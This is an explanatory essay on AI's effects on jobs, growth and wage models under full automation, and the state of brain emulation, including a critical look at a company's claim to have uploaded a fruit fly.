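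The main disagreement is about whether AI caused the fall. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, software firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a tax change that year made it more expensive to employ programmers. These changes affected young people in exposed jobs at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address part of this well by comparing workers within the same firm and month, which removes anything that affects a whole company equally. Their result also held when they left out technology firms. But a company short of money may well cut junior programmers before junior cleaners, and in their comparison that would look like an effect of AI.

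All these figures end by mid-2025, when the best agent could complete one freelance project in forty. If such limited machines did cause the loss of junior jobs, the likeliest explanation is that they took over the simple tasks firms used to give beginners and left the rest of the job to experienced staff. The small effects in Denmark were found among people who used much weaker systems, so they may not hold for stronger ones. In early 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic still found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers, but they did see signs that young people were finding it harder to enter exposed occupations. None of these data show the lasting unemployment that Vinge described.

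### Wanting a person

Some jobs might survive even if machines could do them better, because customers care who does the work. Chess is the usual example, since people still pay to watch human champions who would lose to a program. Few sports fans would accept a faster robot in place of a sprinter. In care, a patient may want the attention of someone who could have been elsewhere and who knows what pain is like. Judges and ministers might also keep their jobs because defendants and voters can hold them responsible, whereas it is hard to see what punishing a machine would achieve.

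The evidence on care is mixed. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues showed health professionals answers to patients' questions from doctors and from ChatGPT, without saying which were which. The professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers in 79% of evaluations and usually found them more empathetic. Other experiments have found that people value the same sympathetic message less if they believe a machine wrote it. People seem to want to know that they are dealing with a person, but they often cannot tell from the words. This preference will protect online and telephone jobs only where the law requires disclosure and companies obey it.

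Preferences also change with price and habit, as they did with lift operators. Someone who prefers a human tutor at $60 an hour may settle for a machine at 60 cents. Sport does not have that problem, but it employs very few people because millions can watch the same match. Care could employ many more, and their pay would depend on how income is shared once machines do most other work.

In law and politics, people may keep their jobs even if machines do most of the work. A judge could sign rulings that a machine had researched and drafted, and a minister could choose between options that a machine had prepared. Whether they still decided anything would depend on whether they could spot a bad ruling or option, and the doctors, pupils and programmers who relied on AI tended to lose that kind of skill or never acquire it. A country could require its judges to practise without the machine, much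 as airlines make pilots fly by hand. Decisions would then be slower and sometimes worse, and a later government could drop the rule.

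## Growth and wages if machines do all the work

Most economic models of full automation predict a much richer world. They differ on how quickly it would get richer and whether people who live on wages would benefit. Both depend mainly on how easily machines can replace workers and on what stays scarce once machines are plentiful.

### Labour that investors can buy

Growth models usually assume that labour and capital, such as machines and buildings, produce output together. If the number of workers is fixed, each extra machine adds less than the one before, just as a second laptop is less useful to an office worker than the first. Investors can buy more machines but can't increase the number of workers, so long-run growth depends on population and better technology. A machine that can do a worker's whole job removes this limit, because investors can then add labour as easily as capital.

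Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wrote output Y as

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so 1% more labour raises output by α%. Labour consists of human workers plus machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first such machines cost more than people, so nobody builds any. Once they become competitive, investors add them as fast as is profitable.

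Let a be the yearly growth of general technology, n the growth of the population and p the rate at which computers get cheaper. Steady growth is then

before: (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

after: (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson chose values he considered cautious: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, a = 1% and n = 1.5%. Computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 34.7%. Before machines replace people, growth is 2.07% / 0.48, or 4.3% a year, and output doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it is 10.4% / 0.23, or 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

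The top of the fraction rises because labour now gets cheaper as quickly as computers do, which by itself would raise growth to about 22%. The bottom shrinks because extra output can buy more of every input, including labour, and this doubles the rate again. But the result depends heavily on computers continuing to get cheaper. If they stopped, the same formulas would give growth of 2.9% before the change and 4.3% after it.

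Machines can speed up growth without being perfect substitutes for people. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (Nordhaus, 2017) presents a model in which the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, growth eventually takes off. Capital does more and more of the work, until output is close to c × B × K, where K is the amount of capital, B is its productivity and c is a constant. If the economy invests a fraction v of its output, capital grows at a rate of v × c × B. That rate rises as machines improve, so growth keeps accelerating. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines improving by 10% a year, growth exceeded the range of the chart after about 70 years. If the elasticity is below 1, improvements in information technology eventually stop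 mattering.

In some models, output becomes infinite on a definite date. Suppose the growth rate rises in proportion to output, because a richer economy can pay for more machine researchers. If growth starts at 3%, the first doubling takes about 17 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so output becomes infinite after 33 years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the model must fail by that date. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result by combining data and capital, either of which alone would produce only finite growth. Production generates data, data lets machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more capital.

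Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, expects no such explosion. In his model, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, the total computing power available, and somewhat faster if machines also do the science. By the figures he cites, the world's computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. An economy growing at that rate would double in less than three years, but its growth would not keep accelerating. Restrepo gets this result because he takes the growth of compute as given. For an explosion, compute would have to grow ever faster as the economy got richer.

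### The tasks left for people

Machines will probably not take over every task at once, and the remaining tasks, which economists call weak links, can hold back everything else. A failed rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, however well its other parts worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the person at it is not 100 million times more productive.

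Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of less than 1, so that every task is essential. The formula is simple if the elasticity is 0.5:

1/Y = the average of 1/Yᵢ over all tasks

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. Suppose each Yᵢ starts at 1, so total output is also 1. If machines then make a share s of the tasks free and unlimited, 1/Yᵢ drops to zero for those tasks, the average of 1/Yᵢ across all tasks falls to 1 − s, and output rises to 1/(1 − s).

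This assumes that the workers who did the automated tasks contribute nothing afterwards. If they instead spread evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers and produces 1/(1 − s) times as much. The average then falls to (1 − s)², and output rises to 1/(1 − s)².

| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move | Years of 2% growth to match the last figure |
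|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ×2 | ×4 | 70 |
| 90% | ×10 | ×100 | 233 |
| 99% | ×100 | ×10,000 | 465 |

Weak links limit growth most when s is small. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%, according to a Princeton summary (2026) of Jones and Tonetti's work. The limit weakens quickly as s approaches 1. If machines went from doing none of the tasks to doing 90% of them in thirty years, a hundredfold rise in output would mean average growth of about 17% a year. Weak links therefore limit how fast output grows much more than how large it eventually becomes.

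The figures are also sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.8 instead of 0.5, automating half the tasks would multiply output by 16 if workers did not move and by 32 if they did.

History supports the idea of weak links. Machines have been taking over tasks for 150 years, while American income per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), connects this with Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift towards services that machines have improved least. Goods that machines make well become cheap and take up less of people's budgets. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, the American private sector would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra capital and labour do not explain.

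From this history, Jones and Tonetti calculate that growth would reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automated as fast as the computer industry has, growth would accelerate until income became infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in this faster scenario is 13% by 2040, and argues that it should be at least 30%, because machines will take over tasks sooner than Jones assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. The two sides differ little on the growth formulas and mainly disagree about how soon machines can do the last few tasks. The past seventy years of automation is weak evidence on this question, because the machines of that period could not do those tasks.

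### Wages before and after the last task

Automation can raise wages as long as some essential tasks remain for people. In the calculation above, machine work is free, so all income goes to workers. Average wages rise fourfold when machines do half the tasks and a hundredfold when they do 90%. Jones (2026) uses the same reasoning in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* to explain why radiologists' pay has risen. Automating three-quarters of a job can make the remaining quarter more valuable. Drivers, however, lose out if a machine can do everything they do.

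Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how complex they are for a machine. If complexity has no upper limit, some tasks always remain for people, although wages may still fall if automation moves too fast. If there is a limit, machines reach it on a definite date and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation after 20 years and after 5, the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the 20-year scenario, wages rise at first but collapse before machines can do everything, because displaced workers crowd into the few tasks left.

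Wages can collapse without falling to zero. In Restrepo's model, they settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. If a firm can rent enough computing power to do an accountant's work for $20 an hour, it won't pay an accountant $25. It can't pay $10 for long either, because a competitor would gain by offering $15 and using the computing power it saved for something else. The wage stops rising once it reaches the cost of replacing the worker, even if the economy becomes a thousand times larger.

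Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked in the old way, they would produce as much per person as people did before AGI. Competitive markets already use workers where they add the most, so the move could not increase total output. The workers must therefore have been adding, and earning, at least that much before they moved.

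The argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and data centres might outbid it for both. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of these resources, and that wages and land rents together would still rise. That would not help a worker who owns no land. The result also concerns total wages, so people with a particular skill could lose badly even if workers as a whole gained.

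Workers fare much worse in Hanson's model, where wages fall as fast as computer prices, so a wage of $40 an hour would drop to $1.25 after ten years. The two models differ in their assumptions about scarcity. In Restrepo's, doubling the compute eventually doubles output, so a unit of compute keeps its value in goods. Hanson assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output, as it would if land were limited, so each additional machine lowers the value of machines and the wages of the workers they could replace.

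| Model | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, elasticity 1.25 | Grows ever faster | Grow ever faster |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation in 20 years | Growth speeds up | Rise, then collapse |
| Restrepo | Grows with compute | Level off at the cost of compute |
| Hanson | Grows 45% a year | Halve every two years |

Hanson's result would change completely if customers kept paying for service by real people. If the exponent for human labour fell from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero, output would double every 27 months and wages would grow by about 30% a year. Restrepo doubts that such demand can keep raising wages. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless machine combined the skills of the world's best. His argument is convincing where people want a result, such as recovery from an illness, but weaker where they want a person's attention for its own sake.

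If compute is the bottleneck, Restrepo expects machines to take over gradually, with workers moving to other tasks. If the bottleneck is knowing how to automate a task, a discovery can suddenly cut a profession's pay, while people doing work that machines still can't do earn large premiums.

### A small share of a large income

In all these models of full automation, labour's share of income falls towards zero, even where wages rise. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* explains this with an economy that can produce without workers, but where workers still make capital more productive. One example is Y = K + √(K × L), with labour fixed at 1. With 100 units of capital, output is 110 and workers earn 5, or 4.5% of it. With 10,000 units, output is 10,100 and workers earn 50, which is ten times as much but only 0.5% of output.

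Restrepo's version compares the computing power of brains and machines. If machines had ten times as much as all human brains together, labour's share could be at most one-eleventh, or about 9%. That is still a long way off by his figures, which put the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and a single brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the computing power of all the computers.

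As labour's share of income falls, a person's income depends more on the capital they own or on what other people decide to give them, though the fall does not by itself make anyone poorer.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus tested whether the American economy was approaching a singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20% a year. He derived six signs from his model and checked them against data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2015. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* used twelve indicators, including three of Nordhaus's signs, interest rates and electricity generation.

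| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's evidence, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth rises | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Strong |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Yes | Mild to strong |
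| Official figures hide rapid productivity growth | No | Not tracked |

Even the two positive results imply that the singularity is far away. Capital's share of income had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when that share reaches 80%, which would happen around 2100, give or take twenty years, if the trend continued. Information technology would take more than a century to reach the same share of the capital stock.

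These tests are better at detecting a singularity under way than at predicting one. Nordhaus extended existing trends in a straight line, and a sudden advance in AI would break those trends. His negative result on the ratio of capital to output may not be evidence against a singularity. The Stanford researchers dropped that test because each unit of capital would probably produce more once machines make everything, so the ratio would fall.

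Stanford found strong evidence of a transformation in two of its twelve indicators, mild evidence in four and no evidence either way in six, but no decisive sign overall. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both were already rising before modern AI, and Stanford counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Their rise fits a slow shift from labour to capital better than a sudden break.

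According to Fortune (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson calculated that US productivity, or output per hour worked, rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and saw this as the start of a payoff from AI. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that people used generative AI in only 5.7% of working hours by mid-2025. To account for all of the extra 1.3 percentage points of growth, AI would have had to make those hours about 23% more productive in one year, so other causes probably contributed.

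Productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But a single quarter is a poor guide, and the bureau's first estimate was 3.6%. Over the whole year productivity rose by 2.4%, and since late 2019 growth has averaged 2.3% a year. That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average since 1947. At 2.4% a year, output per hour takes 29 years to double.

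The same figures show workers' share of business output at 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. After inflation, hourly pay rose by only 0.7% over the year, much less than productivity. The models of full automation predict changes in this direction, but workers' share can also fall because of higher profits or weaker bargaining power, even if machines replace no one.

### Sharing the income

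If labour's share approaches zero, people without capital will need another source of income, however rich the world is. Restrepo mentions a universal income and treating compute as a public resource, much like land. These ideas can be combined, since public ownership and taxes are ways to fund a universal income.

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The usual objection is that it costs too much. In an economy that produces $90,000 per person, paying everyone $12,000 a year would take 13% of output. The reply is that full automation would make the payment much easier to afford. If output per person rose tenfold, the same payment would take 1.3%.

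The $12,000 payment could become affordable even without growth. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) calculates the payment a government can fund, as a share of output, by multiplying capital's share of income by the fraction of capital income the government keeps after costs. A government that kept 20% could fund the $12,000 once capital's share reached 67%. Capital's share of American business output is now roughly 47%. The greater danger is timing, because in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario wages collapse before full automation.

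With shared ownership, people receive dividends instead of relying on a government payment. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and data centres and pay out the returns, as Alaska's fund has done with oil money since 1982. One objection is that investors already expect AI to be profitable, so the fund would have to pay a high price for its shares. Defenders can reply that even a small stake would be worth a great deal if growth accelerated sharply. An investment of $1,000 that grew by 20% a year would be worth about $237,000 after thirty years. If growth stayed ordinary, the fund would earn much less, but most people would still have wages. Hanson likewise finds that human incomes could rise quickly while wages fell, provided people kept a constant share of the capital.

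Governments could also tax compute, either when companies buy chips or when they use computing time. Jones raises the idea of taxing AI chips, although he would spend the money on making AI safer. The main objection is that the tax would discourage investment in the computing power that makes the economy grow, and would push data centres into countries without it. Supporters can reply that a government that relied on taxing wages would lose most of its revenue as labour's share fell, so it would have to tax capital in some form. It could also tax computing services where customers use them, so that companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving their data centres. Slower automation might even help workers for a time. Korinek and Suh found that it could raise wages considerably, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output.

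## Building a working copy of a brain

Mind uploading means running a copy of a particular person's mind on a computer. Most proposals start with a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail, not only its outward behaviour. Nobody has yet emulated the whole brain of any animal, though biologists have mapped every neuron in a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. In March 2026 a company announced, wrongly, that it had uploaded a fly.

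### Copying behaviour and copying causes

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means that works, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the causes inside the system. The report's example of simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could write convincing new entries in that person's style.

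If somebody asked about a childhood holiday missing from the diary, the diary model would probably make up a plausible story. An emulation would recall the holiday if the person's brain still held a memory of it, and otherwise would say that it couldn't remember. More training on the diary would not help the diary model, because a diary contains far less information than a brain, and many different brains could have produced the same diary.

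The distinction goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that set out what the technology would require. They also put it in mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I the input from its senses and O its output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

The function f determines how each state leads to the next, and g turns the state into behaviour, O. A simulation only has to produce the same O. An emulation must also have the same f, although it may store the states in a different form.

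Even a perfect emulation would soon behave differently from the original, because brains are probably chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two copies grow over time. However, living brains are also full of random noise, and a person would have acted slightly differently if that noise had been different. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore only require an emulation to behave within the range expected of the original.

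One kind of emulation would behave and learn like a human being in general. Another would resemble a particular brain more than any other and keep most of that person's memories and skills. Uploading needs the second kind, which is much harder to build and to check. Whether the result would be conscious, or would be the same person, is a separate question.

### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail for modelling a brain. The two coarsest treat the brain as a set of modules or connected regions and are too crude to capture an individual. The finest covers quantum interactions between molecules and may be impossible to compute. The table gives the levels in between, with the roadmap's estimates of the computing speed needed to run a human brain in real time. Each level includes everything in the rows above it.

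| Level | What the model adds | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Pulses of single neurons, changing synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages inside each neuron | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, activity of genes | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
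| 9 | Positions of those complexes in the cell | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

The fastest supercomputers exceed 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is already fast enough for level 4, but memory is a bigger problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse neuron takes up 15 to 30 kilobytes. At that size, 86 billion human neurons would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the best AI chips of 2025. The chips would also have to exchange signals fast enough to keep up with one another. A large data centre could meet these requirements, but level 5 would need ten thousand times as much computation, and level 6 ten million times as much.

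Whether a coarse level is enough depends on what physicists call scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour isn't affected by small-scale details. One computer can emulate another by copying its bits and ignoring the electrons, because a slightly different current still gives the same bit. Turbulent water lacks scale separation because small eddies can grow and change the large ones. If the brain were like turbulent water at every scale, emulation would be infeasible.

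The evidence is mixed on how much small-scale detail a working copy of a brain would need. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision, so small events sometimes have large effects. But people keep their memories and characters through fevers, drunkenness and the constant replacement of the brain's molecules, so a great deal of the detail can't matter much.

Experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap mostly favoured levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. This informal poll is weak evidence, but no experiment has shown which level is needed. To find out, researchers would have to model the same animal at several levels and compare each model with the animal, and they don't yet have enough data to do this even for a worm.

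Work on worms shows that a wiring diagram alone misses some of the signalling between neurons. In a 2023 experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in a worm's head and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can change a cell's behaviour for seconds or hours, and no model of the worm includes them.

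### Preserving the brain

Anyone who wants to be uploaded with foreseeable methods will have to die first, because imaging every synapse requires cutting the brain into very thin slices. The brain must therefore keep its fine structure after death, possibly for decades.

The best-tested method of preserving a brain is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described in 2015. They pumped glutaraldehyde, a chemical that locks proteins in place, through an animal's blood vessels. They then added antifreeze and cooled the brain to −135 °C, which turned it into a glass-like solid without forming ice crystals. After they rewarmed the brain, electron microscope images showed neurons and synapses that looked intact. The method won the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes for preserving a whole rabbit brain in 2016 and a whole pig brain in 2018.

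Chemical fixation kills the brain's cells and stops all electrical activity. This may not matter for long-term memory. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients still have their memories when they wake up. Long-term memories must therefore depend on lasting physical structure. Nobody has shown that a chemically fixed brain retains all of that structure, since nobody has read a memory out of one. In a 2025 survey of 312 neuroscientists by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, about 70% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that an emulation could in theory be built from a preserved brain.

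Delay is the main threat at this stage. Brain cells start to break down within minutes of the heart stopping, and small blood vessels become blocked, so the chemicals no longer reach every part of the brain. The prize-winning results came from anaesthetised animals that died from the procedure itself. A person who died unexpectedly and reached a laboratory hours later would be preserved much less well.

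### Slicing, imaging and tracing

The next steps produce a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The largest so far is of a male fruit fly. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes how the team cut the nervous system into 66 pieces, scanned the surface of each with an electron microscope, shaved off a layer about a ten-thousandth as thick as a human hair, and scanned again. The scanning kept seven microscopes running for a year.

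The main obstacle to imaging a human brain this way is its size. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre of tissue contains 10¹⁵ points. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at two bytes per point the images would fill 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 billion one-terabyte drives. Compression could shrink the images about a hundredfold. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

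Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice. The thinnest fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and a single mistake can split a neuron in two or join it to a neighbour, assigning thousands of synapses to the wrong cell. People therefore have to proofread the result. The first complete map of an adult fly's brain contains about 140,000 neurons and took 33 person-years to proofread.

Human neurons are larger and more tangled. Experts working on a cubic millimetre of cortex surgically removed from an epilepsy patient spent over three and a half hours correcting each neuron, and the first release included only 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000. At that rate, correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 150 million person-years.

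No one expects to trace the neurons by hand. The latest AI methods make some of the most important tracing errors at most a tenth as often as earlier methods did. The research organisation E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, so that software can match fragments of the same cell across a gap. In a small piece of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. Finished maps still have gaps. In the male fly map, only 40.1% of connections have proofread neurons at both ends, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026).

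### From wiring to activity

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but little about what each connection does. Electron microscope images show hardly anything about which receptors a synapse has, which ion channels a neuron uses or how easily it fires. They also capture a single moment, so they do not show the rules by which synapses change as an animal learns.

Researchers could fill in these details by recording each neuron in the living brain before mapping it, but recording is much harder to scale up than mapping. Microscopes can take years to map a preserved brain, whereas recording equipment has to follow all the neurons in a living brain at once without damaging them. Nobody has simultaneously recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal, even a worm. In mice, imaging with light can distinguish single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. In people, a probe inserted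 during surgery can record about a hundred neurons for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible.

Researchers building a human emulation would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. The plan is to learn the rules for doing this from small animals, whose brains researchers can both map and record, and then apply them to people.

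An experiment on fly vision shows that wiring can reveal a good deal about function. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of about 45,000 model neurons, connected as in the fly's visual system. They then adjusted the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion in film clips. Without any training on recordings of neurons, the model cells developed known properties of the real ones, such as responding most strongly to movement in a particular direction. The result depended on having the correct wiring. But this part of the fly brain repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, and the researchers knew what it was for, neither of which is true of most of the human cortex.

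A model can match recorded activity and still have the wrong properties, because different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties can produce the same activity. Researchers learn more by switching a neuron on and seeing which others respond. The connectome makes such experiments far more practical by showing which neurons are connected. A fly brain has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, but only 0.01% of them are connected, which leaves about two million to test.

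### Running the model and giving it a body

Once every neuron has its properties, a computer can run the model. The usual simple choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Incoming pulses add charge, which slowly leaks away. If the charge reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a pulse and its charge resets to zero. This model ignores the neuron's shape and most of its chemistry.

Computers can already run such models at human scale. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But nobody has a wiring map of a human brain, so they estimated the connections from brain scans in which each point covers a cube of tissue three millimetres wide. The model's individual connections are not those of any person, so the danger at this stage is running a detailed model with the wrong contents.

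A brain model also needs a body and surroundings, real or virtual. Without them, it receives no meaningful input and its output has no effects. The difficulty is deciding how strongly a touch should excite each sensory neuron and how a burst of activity in a motor neuron should move a leg. If a separate program does most of the conversion between the model's signals and the body's movements and sensations, the body may move well even if the brain model is poor.

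Testing a model of a brain is difficult because the model can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reasons. A good test uses situations that the builders didn't use to tune the model, and measures its internal activity as well as its movements. For example, researchers can silence the same neuron in the model and in a living animal and see whether both change in the same way. For an upload, the test would also have to cover memories that only the original person had.

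### From worms to people

The table summarises progress in the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed in September 2025, with the fly's entry updated for 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in several animals | About half | Crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80%, slowly | Holding position in a current |
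| Fruit fly | 166,691 | All | Tens of thousands | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Activity in parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% | Hundreds | Rough activity patterns in scans |

The roundworm C. elegans is the best argument against optimism about emulating brains. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work, but forty years later nobody has emulated its nervous system. The most complete model, BAAIWorm, contains 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and crawls in a realistic zigzag. Models trained on recordings from 284 worms can predict neural activity for about 20 seconds. Extending this to two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms, if accuracy keeps improving with more data at the same rate.

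The worm is harder to emulate than its small size suggests, though. Most of its neurons send graded signals instead of pulses, its body bends while researchers try to track the cells, and up to half of the synaptic connections differ between two worms of the same age. The effort has also been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The attempts to emulate the worm therefore show that a connectome is not enough, but not that a well-funded project with better recordings would fail.

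Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can watch most of the brain at work. One team recorded over 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours and is now mapping the same fish's wiring. Having both would be ideal for learning how structure determines function. But the team captured only about one image per second, roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons. Faster methods that detect individual pulses have recorded about a quarter to a third of the brain, in one fish.

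The fly has the most complete map of any animal with a brain of this size. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, published the wiring of a male's brain and nerve cord in September. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), counted 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call the map the largest brain map to date. The nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, contains the circuits that move the legs and wings. Earlier models of the female brain lacked it, so the new map should let modellers replace some guesswork with real wiring.

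Even that map leaves out the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes another map of a fly's whole nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026. This one traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. It suggests that local circuits control much of a fly's behaviour, and that the brain directs less of it than biologists had assumed. An emulation that copied only the brain would lack these circuits.

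The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. Mapping the whole brain in five years would take 40 to 50 advanced microscopes, which is expensive but conceivable. Recording neural activity across the whole brain is not conceivable, so the mouse will be the first animal whose emulation depends on inferring function from structure.

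### The Eon Systems fly

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg of the San Francisco company Eon Systems wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the company had uploaded a fruit fly with "91% behavior accuracy". A video showed a virtual fly following taste cues towards food, stopping to clean its antennae when virtual dust collected on them, and then eating.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which appeared two days later, is much more cautious. The company combined existing models of the fly's brain, visual system and body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program goes through a loop:

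1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how this activity spreads through about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into simple instructions such as "turn left" or "groom".
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

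The brain model moves the legs only indirectly, through separate controllers trained to imitate real flies. Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, from which you can roughly predict what the car will do without modelling the engine. A real fly has over a thousand descending neurons. Eon used only a few, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The visual system runs but has little influence on what the simulated fly does.

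The virtual fly can't learn, because its synapses never change. It also has no hormones and hardly any internal state, so it responds the same way whether or not it has just eaten. By Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria, it falls well short of even a generic fly, which would have to show the full range of the species' behaviour and learning.

The 91% figure matches a result from a brain model without a body that Philip Shiu, now at Eon, and colleagues published in 2024. The model's predictions about the fly's feeding and grooming circuits, such as which neurons would respond to a taste or be needed for a movement, agreed with experiments in 91% of 164 cases. This was impressive because the model had only one adjustable number, the overall strength of the synapses, which the team set using the response to sugar. The result shows that wiring alone can be used to predict a good deal about simple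 circuits linking a sense to a movement. But it does not measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves, and Eon's technical account gives no figure for that.

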